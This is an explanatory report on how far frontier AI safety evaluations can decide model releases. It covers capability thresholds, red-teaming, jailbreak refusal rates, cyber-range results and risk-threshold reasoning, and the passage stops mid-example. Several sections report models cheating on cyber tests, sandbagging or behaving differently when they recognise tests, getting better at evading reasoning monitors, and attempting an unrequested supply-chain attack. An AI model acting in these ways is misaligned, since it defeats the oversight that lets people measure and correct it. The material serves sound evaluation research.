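# How far technical safety evaluations should determine the release of AI models

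## How frontier models are tested and released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. The models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The company that trains a model, its developer, normally controls its release. Before release, the developer runs safety evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what a user can make it do despite its safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, or limiting who may use it. Private testing organisations and government institutes often run their own evaluations. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about how much this testing can settle.

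Developers put most of their testing effort into a few severe dangers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company policies, and the dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Developers also test for more ordinary harms, such as bad answers to people who mention suicide.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) defines risk, following an international product-safety standard, as the probability of a harm to people combined with its severity. Many evaluations measure ability, which is only one component of risk, so developers often use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A developer's safety framework is its published policy linking test results to safeguards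 and release decisions. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

### From training to launch: Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with them, describes the steps that led to the release.

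Anthropic first trained the model on a very large amount of public, private and machine-generated data, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. During training, it saved copies of the model and tested several of them. One was a "helpful-only" version, without the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Testers want such a version because a refusal can hide whether the model could do the task.

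Anthropic's own staff ran most of the evaluations. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether the model reached CB-1, and treated it as if it had. The company concluded that the model did not reach CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

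The strongest evidence pointing towards CB-2 came from a harmless stand-in task. Six biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The sample was small, but the result bears directly on whether the model can replace rare expertise.

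Outside groups also tested the model. METR, a nonprofit research group, tested how far it could automate AI research. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking ability, the strength of its safeguards against hacking, and its general behavior. A panel from the consultancy Deloitte tested its knowledge of biological weapons. Anthropic uses such results as one input to its risk assessment and its launch decision.

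The company then added safeguards to the public version. The main ones were classifiers, programs that detect content about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and the building of rival frontier models. When a classifier is triggered in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app notifies the user. Anthropic chose wide coverage over precision to launch sooner, and expected to refine the classifiers afterwards.

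Anthropic's subject experts wrote up their findings and collected comments from colleagues. The file then went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision on how the new model changed the company's existing risk assessment. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a small number of trusted partners, starting with organisations that defend critical software. The system card runs to more than 300 pages, and Anthropic corrected it twice that month. One correction changed a risk rating in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body.

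Test results can also interrupt development, as they did with OpenAI's model Astra. A model meets OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, Critical, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra. According to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

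Further tests convinced OpenAI that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, reported that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks and now judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later, with plans to let only a small group of testers use it for advanced security work at first. Crossing the threshold required OpenAI to have stronger safeguards in place during development and before launch, but it did not forbid a release.

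### Kinds of evaluation

The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, described the main kinds of evaluation soon after its founding, and developers still use all of them.

- A question set is a fixed exam for models. DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with a US government testing centre, has 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful applications. The best models score about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.
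- In expert red-teaming, specialists spend time with a model and try to draw dangerous help out of it or to break its safeguards. For Mythos 5, biologists probed each stage of making a weapon and scored the model's help on a standard scale.
- A human uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only existing tools. Anthropic gave seven chemists with doctorates access to the model, gave three others only the internet, and had outside experts grade the work of both groups.
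- An agent task tests a model that plans and acts over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had Astra write attacks for 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. In the process the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
- A safeguard test measures how well the protections hold against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, against 59% for the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

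These methods differ widely in cost and depth. The AI Safety Institute described question sets as broad but shallow, and used the results to decide where to send its red-teamers. Question sets also make it easy to track change over time. For example, language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

In the institute's early work with the firm Faculty AI, users broke models' safeguards immediately with basic prompts, and more elaborate jailbreaks took a couple of hours. By June 2026, Anthropic judged its own cyber safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

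### Release options and the parties involved

A developer can keep a finished model for its own staff. It can offer trusted access, which limits the release to selected users. It can open the model to everyone through an app or a programming interface while keeping the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on servers it controls. It can stage the release, starting with a weaker version or a small group and expanding from there. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. Developers also combine these options. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic again released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users.

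An evaluator is anyone who runs the tests, and the developer's own staff usually do the most testing. Private evaluators include METR and Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks on models. Government evaluators include Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of the national standards agency.

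AI safety institutes do not license models. In 2024, the British institute described itself as a secondary check and said it was not a regulator. It also said that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe" and was not responsible for the release decisions of the companies whose systems it tested.

Regulators, by contrast, enforce legal duties. For example, California's Senate Bill 53, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk.

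### From GPT-2 to the end of 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive writing. It released progressively larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. Some researchers thought OpenAI was too cautious, but the episode turned the way a model is released into a safety question of its own.

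Formal policies came later, in 2023, when METR introduced the idea of a safety framework and the first company began to pilot one that September. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Three of them had yet to give the British institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

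The next month, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), agreeing to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Most risk management was still voluntary at the time of the report, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it a legal requirement.

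The United States moved towards more testing in 2026, mainly by agreement with AI companies. In May the government signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change of approach. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework for the federal government to work with developers of "covered frontier models", according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a testing framework in August but had still not published it in September.

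On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The administration and the signatories met on 3 December and set dates for carrying it out. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of December and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

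The US government had asked developers not to give the British institute new American models before release, but it dropped that request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

### Four questions in one

Arguments about whether a developer should release a model often run four questions together.

The crop-disease exercise, the chemists' trial and the red-teamers' scores are evidence about what Mythos 5 can do and how much it helps people. Experts can dispute that evidence on scientific grounds, such as whether the sample was large enough, whether the task resembled the real danger, or whether the testers got the model to perform at its best.

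Estimating a risk does not settle whether it is acceptable. Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons was low, but higher than for any of its previous models and with significant uncertainty. Two people can accept that conclusion and still disagree about releasing the model, because one will tolerate more risk in exchange for the model's benefits. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues describe risk management as estimating how likely and how severe a harm is at one stage, and deciding whether to accept it at a later one.

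Someone may think the risk of releasing a model is worth taking and still deny that a private company has the right to take it on behalf of everyone a failure would hurt. Skill in testing models does not give an organization that right. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has that skill but expressly leaves release decisions to others.

The last decision is who gets access, and it is rarely all or nothing. A model that is too dangerous for anonymous users may be valuable to a hospital's security team or a vaccine laboratory. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models with the same weights, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a short list of partners.

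## What a test result says about risk

A test score records how a model behaved on certain tasks under certain conditions. A release decision depends on how likely and how severe harm to people would be, and it takes several inferences to get from the score to that judgement. Suppose a model does well on a set of chemistry questions. To conclude from that score that a release would be dangerous, an evaluator has to show that the score reflects a real ability in chemistry, and that the ability would carry over to an attacker using the model or to the model acting on its own. The evaluator also has to show that the model's safeguards would not stop the resulting plan, and that the plan would get past outside defences, such as suppliers who check their customers.

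Harm occurs only if every step leading to it succeeds. An argument for safety therefore has to show only that one step will reliably fail. Most of the dispute over evaluations is about whether current tests can show this.

### From a score to an ability

Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to start an epidemic, by using proxies, which are harmless or simulated tasks that seem to call for the same skills. They then infer from the results whether the model could do the dangerous task. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the conditions for that inference. A low score is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. A model that could reach the same end in a way the proxy doesn't measure might fail the test and still be dangerous.

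It is hard to know in advance which tasks a model must be able to do before it can do others. The security company Irregular sorts its hacking challenges into four levels of difficulty. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's older model GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 14% on the Easy challenges, 15% on Medium and 17% on Hard. GPT-6 Astra's rates were 63%, 30% and 39%, and neither model solved a challenge at the top level, Elite. Chance may explain some of this pattern, but both models did better on Hard than on Medium, which is a reason not to assume that a model that fails one task will also fail a harder-looking one.

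A low score can also come from a weak test. Drawing out a model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation, includes choosing the prompts, the tools and the amount of computing the model may use. Britain's AI Security Institute found that standard evaluations cap that computing, and that raising the caps changes both the measured ability and how fast the best models appear to improve. If two evaluators give the same model the same tasks, the one that allows less computing may miss an ability that the other finds.

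High scores can be misleading too. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer in a file the testers forgot to remove, for example, has shown some resourcefulness but not the hacking skill the test was supposed to measure. Small design choices can also affect results. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic warned results can shift when testers reorder the answer options or switch from multiple-choice to open questions.

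Sometimes the score measures the wrong thing. Anthropic gives the example of a test that counts refusals in conversations about suicide. A model that refused every such conversation would get a perfect score but wouldn't direct anyone in crisis to human help.

### From an ability to harm

Risk depends as much on who uses an ability as on whether the model has it. An expert tester may get more out of a model than a novice attacker could, while a hostile government may get more than any tester. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can sometimes make a sound case that the risk of human misuse is low by giving themselves an advantage over users. They can test a version without safety training and train it further on the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished product. If the testers still fail, ordinary users will probably fail too.

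Testers cannot make that comparison when the worry is a model acting by itself. They would need to find something close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that they have. A model might also cause harm in a way that no person had thought to test. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential case for this kind of testing, already listed unknown threats among its limitations and called evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

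Whether an attack then does any damage depends on the target's defences. Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which has tried out frontier models for defending public services, cautions in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) that a high benchmark score need not carry over to real systems. Tests can also understate risk. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a released model may later use other models as tools, and that society may be less resilient than people had assumed. A developer can therefore test a model thoroughly and still have little evidence about what it will do six months later, when it is used with new software.

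The last link is the protection that the developer adds. Evaluators first test the model without safeguards to measure what an attacker could get if every protection failed, then test it with safeguards to measure how much of that an attacker could still get.

A refusal rate does not measure the harm left after safeguards, which depends on how refusal and other protections work together against a persistent user. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and did not refuse the other 8.5%. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past refusal, someone who tried ten times would get at least one request through with a probability of about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, however, and an answer that is not a refusal may still be useless. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers higher risk.

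Safeguard results also go out of date. OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance had slipped in its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and adjusted what the models refuse, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The problem is worse for models with open weights because anyone can retrain them. AISI studied open-weight protein models whose makers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but it would not necessarily survive further training on new data (fine-tuning).

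### Why passing and failing carry different weight

A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a model's failure in a test shows only that the testers did not get it to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, base their critique on this asymmetry in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities and, with enough effort, assess some misuse risks, but cannot establish upper bounds, reliably forecast what future models will do, or robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. They conclude that evaluations should not be the main way of ensuring that AI systems are safe.

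Luca Righetti seems to make the opposite point in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024). Righetti argues that making a weapon takes far more than basic biology, so it is reassuring if a model fails a basic biology test, but a pass need not show danger. A terrorist with a good biology tutor still has to obtain materials, grow the organism and keep it alive. On this view, when a model passes an easy test, the testers mainly learn that they need a harder one.

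The two arguments address different questions. Barnett and Thiergart ask whether a score captures the model's ability. Success is solid evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is weak evidence that it lacks it. Righetti asks how far the tested ability is from real harm. An easy test requires much less ability than causing harm does, so a model can pass it and still be far from dangerous, but it would be surprising for a dangerous model to fail it.

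The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model could give serious help with a weapon. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the following results for three kinds of test.

| Test | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a harmless model passes | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a fail |
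|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test, thorough elicitation | 95% | 60% | 15% | 1% |
| Easy test, weak elicitation | 50% | 30% | 16% | 7% |
| Hard, realistic test | 40% | 1% | 82% | 6% |

With thorough elicitation, the easy test behaves as Righetti describes. If the model fails, the estimate drops from 10% to about 1%, and if it passes, the estimate barely changes. Weak elicitation removes most of that reassurance, as Barnett and Thiergart complain. The hard test is nearly the reverse, since a pass is alarming and a fail barely changes the estimate. A testing programme therefore needs both kinds of test, and how much a fail should reassure evaluators depends on how thoroughly they tried to elicit the capability.

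All the figures in the table are also valid only if the tests cover the dangerous capability, and this condition is the hardest to check. For example, a model that fails every biology test may still be good at hacking.

### A strong positive result: Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two models had passed a hard, realistic test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. An earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, had a planted route of 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the route, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and getting through 22 steps on average. But AISI acknowledged that its earlier ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, so it was unclear how far those successes would carry over to a well-run network.

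AISI spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches each machine for attacks. AISI planted no route through it. The models started on an attacker's machine with network access and no login details. Their only instruction was the goal of taking administrative control of the research systems by recovering the scrambled form of one password.

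GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy simulation in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth, Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

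This result is about as firm as evidence gets for the first step, from score to ability. Doubts about whether the testers drew out the model's full ability don't weaken it, because better tools or a bigger budget could only improve the result. AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

A test result can be a lower bound on a different ability from the one the test was meant to measure. A fault in the range's router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking in from outside. The two models therefore demonstrated that they could take over a hardened network from a foothold within it. AISI plans to test the inside and outside starting positions separately in the next version.

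The later links are much less certain. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond, and a run of 15 hours would give such staff time to act. One of Windows' defences for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, while most real organisations rely on cloud services. AISI also ran both models with their safeguards disabled.

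Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, drew a roughly proportionate conclusion from the test. In his view, it does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But judging by the security practices that the NCSC usually finds, he considered it possible, even "perhaps likely", that one of the newest models, working alone, would compromise some British companies' networks. That judgement relies on the agency's knowledge of real networks, which no cyber range could supply. Help Net Security reports that Haigh also expects open-weight models with comparable skills during 2027. OpenAI's safeguards will not restrain those models.

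### What a run of clean trials can prove

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, which is enough to establish that it can usually do so. The 95% lower bound on its true success rate under those conditions is about 78%. Twelve failures would have been much less informative, because a model that failed every time could still have a true success rate of about 22%, which would be very useful to an attacker.

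The general rule is simple to derive. Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction p of cases, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no harm at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

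A run of 300 clean trials is compatible with a failure rate of 1%. To show a rate below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials if one of them failed. Running 3 million trials is feasible for a short question that a program can grade, but not for a long agent task. At $168 a run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 3 million runs would cost about $500 million. Yet rates that low can matter, because a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 100 times a day in a service that handled 100 million requests daily. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm and on the risk threshold someone has set.

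All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble a random sample of real use. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to one independent trial than to 300. Adversaries depart further from these assumptions because they search for inputs that make the model fail, then reuse and share them. A weakness may affect only one request in a billion in ordinary traffic, but someone who knows about it can exploit it nearly every time. Adversaries can also approach their goal over several messages. Anthropic warns, according to Ryan, that a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

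The search for jailbreaks is getting easier to automate. In February 2026 AISI described a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. People who test safeguards therefore often report how long the safeguards took to break instead of how often the model failed. By December 2025 the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours over successive models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. They had still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. Hours of expert effort are a meaningful measure of a defence, but no formula converts them into a probability of harm.

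### Models that recognise tests

The model itself can also make the trials unlike real use. It may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. It could underperform on purpose to hide an ability (sandbagging), or behave well only while it seems to be under observation. Ordinary software does neither. Running more trials does not solve the problem, because the model can recognise those as tests too.

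Models readily pick up clues. In an exercise published in April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed-off part of its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. Evaluation awareness is also increasing. In the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, so a fake company that convinced one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

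The little evidence there is suggests that models which recognise tests do not always behave better in them, so test results do not always overstate how well they behave in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a comparison in which models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable test cases. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, and suggests that a model's beliefs about the purpose of a test help to explain the gap. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still useful for ranking models.

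A developer ranking two versions of a model can tolerate an error that affects both, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs the actual rate of bad behaviour. An error of unknown size and direction is a serious obstacle to estimating that rate. The problem matters most for rare and severe behaviour, because a comparison with everyday use would contain few examples of it or none.

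### A weak negative result: Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer argues that its models are safe when tests alone cannot establish it. The report divides its case on misalignment, which is a model acting on aims that its developer did not intend, into eight claims. These include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment did exist.

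Anthropic supports its claim about unnoticed misalignment with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment tests. It says that each makes the problem "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it very unlikely. Combining them this way is reasonable if the four are largely independent. But if the earlier models also recognised their tests, the first and last lines of evidence share a flaw, and combining them adds less confidence than it seems to. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

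METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

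Those judgements are consistent, just as a person can believe that a house is probably not on fire and that its smoke alarm is unreliable. METR was confident mostly because the models had limited ability to cause a catastrophe. That reason weakens with each new generation, so it gives less support for later releases. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

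The review also has limits. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks.

METR has reached similar verdicts on the separate danger that AI systems will automate research and development. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the catastrophic risk from this as very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that rating. For the August report, METR had much more access, including to extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found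 it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The better access allowed METR to question a particular finding as well as criticise the argument.

When tests before release cannot rule out bad behaviour, developers rely more on catching it afterwards. They commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions, the reasoning it writes as it works, or both. This fallback is also weakening. AISI has tracked how easily monitors can catch frontier models during its pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are declining, some faster than the institute had expected. In some of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning, according to the system card quoted by thezvi.

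AISI disclosed that during one of its routine cyber tests in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a software supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites the incident as evidence that developers cannot yet guarantee how these systems will behave, and so need to be able to see what the systems are doing.

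## How much risk is acceptable

Suppose evaluators could overcome every weakness in their tests and work out exactly how likely a release was to cause each kind of harm, and how severe the harm would be. The developer would still have to decide whether to accept that harm. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Safety tests, at their best, estimate the harm that a release would do.
2. A developer should release a model only if that harm is acceptable given the model's benefits.
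3. Safety tests do not measure whether a harm is acceptable.
4. So safety tests alone cannot settle whether a developer should release a model.

Someone who accepts this conclusion can still regard the risk estimate as the most important input to the decision. For example, a person who would tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster, but not a 1% chance, needs to know which risk a release carries.

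The first premise is slightly too narrow, since evaluators can also measure benefits, such as how much faster a model helps engineers repair security flaws. But even tests that measure both risks and benefits cannot decide whether to release a model. Suppose a release would save 500 lives through better medicine and cause 50 deaths through misuse. Some people would readily accept that trade-off, while others would object that the 50 never agreed to it. Further measurement of the model would not settle their disagreement.

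That objection also affects the second premise. Some people believe that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, however much others stand to gain. They would drop the words "given the model's benefits" and set a fixed limit on risk instead of weighing risks against benefits. An exact estimate of the risk would then settle whether a release exceeds the limit, but tests can't determine what the limit should be.

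Researchers can measure which risks people accept, either by asking them or by observing their choices, and a critic might use this to attack the third premise. But such research is not a safety evaluation, because it studies people rather than a model. Even if done well, it would not settle whether people are right to accept those risks, or what to do when they disagree.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

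A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that someone will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares such limits with the capability thresholds that developers mostly use. A risk threshold might forbid a release that added more than a given number of percentage points to the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage. A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, describes what a model can do, but not how often anyone would use it for an attack or how much damage would follow.

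Risk depends on more than the model itself. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, notes that the risk can change with the data, the computing resources or the conditions of deployment. A model may carry far less risk when only 50 vetted security teams can use it than when the public can download it, even though it crosses the same capability threshold in both cases.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but think that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for developers to base release decisions directly on them. They recommend that a developer first set risk thresholds, use them to set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds in practice. Setting a risk threshold matters even if nobody applies it to a particular model. Without one, a developer that promises stronger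 safeguards once a model gives "significant" help with a weapon can't show that this capability threshold is set at the right level.

Anyone who sets a risk threshold has to weigh harm against benefit, decide how much the cost of reducing a risk should count, and choose how to treat uncertainty.

Weighing harm against benefit includes considering who suffers the harm and who gets the benefit. Regulators often set stricter limits for bystanders than for workers, who at least earn a wage from the dangerous activity. Most of the people killed by an AI-assisted epidemic would be bystanders who might never have used the model.

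Reducing a risk also has drawbacks. Broad filters block some legitimate biologists along with dangerous users, and a month of extra testing delays any benefits from the model. A threshold set without considering these drawbacks could keep a useful model off the market to remove a trivial danger. But if they count for too much, a developer can excuse almost any risk by showing that reducing it would have large drawbacks.

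Uncertainty matters because risk estimates come with a range. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of a disaster, and evaluators' best estimate is 1 in 10,000, but they cannot exclude 1 in 500. The release passes if the best estimate is enough, but fails if the developer must be confident that the risk is under the limit. Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to leave a safety margin for, among other things, tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, later gains in ability, and safeguards that users get around. The size of the margin depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one.

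### Limits in other industries

Other industries have had numerical limits on risk for decades. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, an airliner flying 4,000 hours a year would suffer such a failure about once in 250,000 years. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

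The nuclear bands follow a general scheme from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at British workplaces. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. In the top region, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, apart from exceptional cases. In the bottom region, the regulator would not usually require further action to reduce the risk. In the middle region, people may tolerate a risk for the sake of the benefits, but only if the operator keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE sets the upper boundary at an individual yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. The lower boundary is 1 in a million for both.

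Under ALARP, an operator must adopt a further safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, explains the calculation for sites that store large amounts of dangerous chemicals. It values preventing one expected death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. The operator multiplies the benefit by a factor that starts at 1 and grows as the risk approaches the upper limit, with a suggested maximum of 10. So a plant near the limit might have to spend up to £16.5 million for each expected death it could prevent.

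In practice ALARP constrains companies more than the upper limits, which HSE says rarely force changes because most British industries already keep risks well below them. Meeting a numerical limit is not always enough either. In the late 1990s the average yearly risk of death from gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is inside the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took firm enforcement action, partly because some landlords were putting their tenants at risk by skipping cheap safety checks. A developer that followed the same approach could not stop improving its safeguards as soon as it had met its threshold.

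### One estimate and several verdicts

Suppose releasing a model would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills 1,000 people, and that everyone involved accepts these figures, which are invented for this example.

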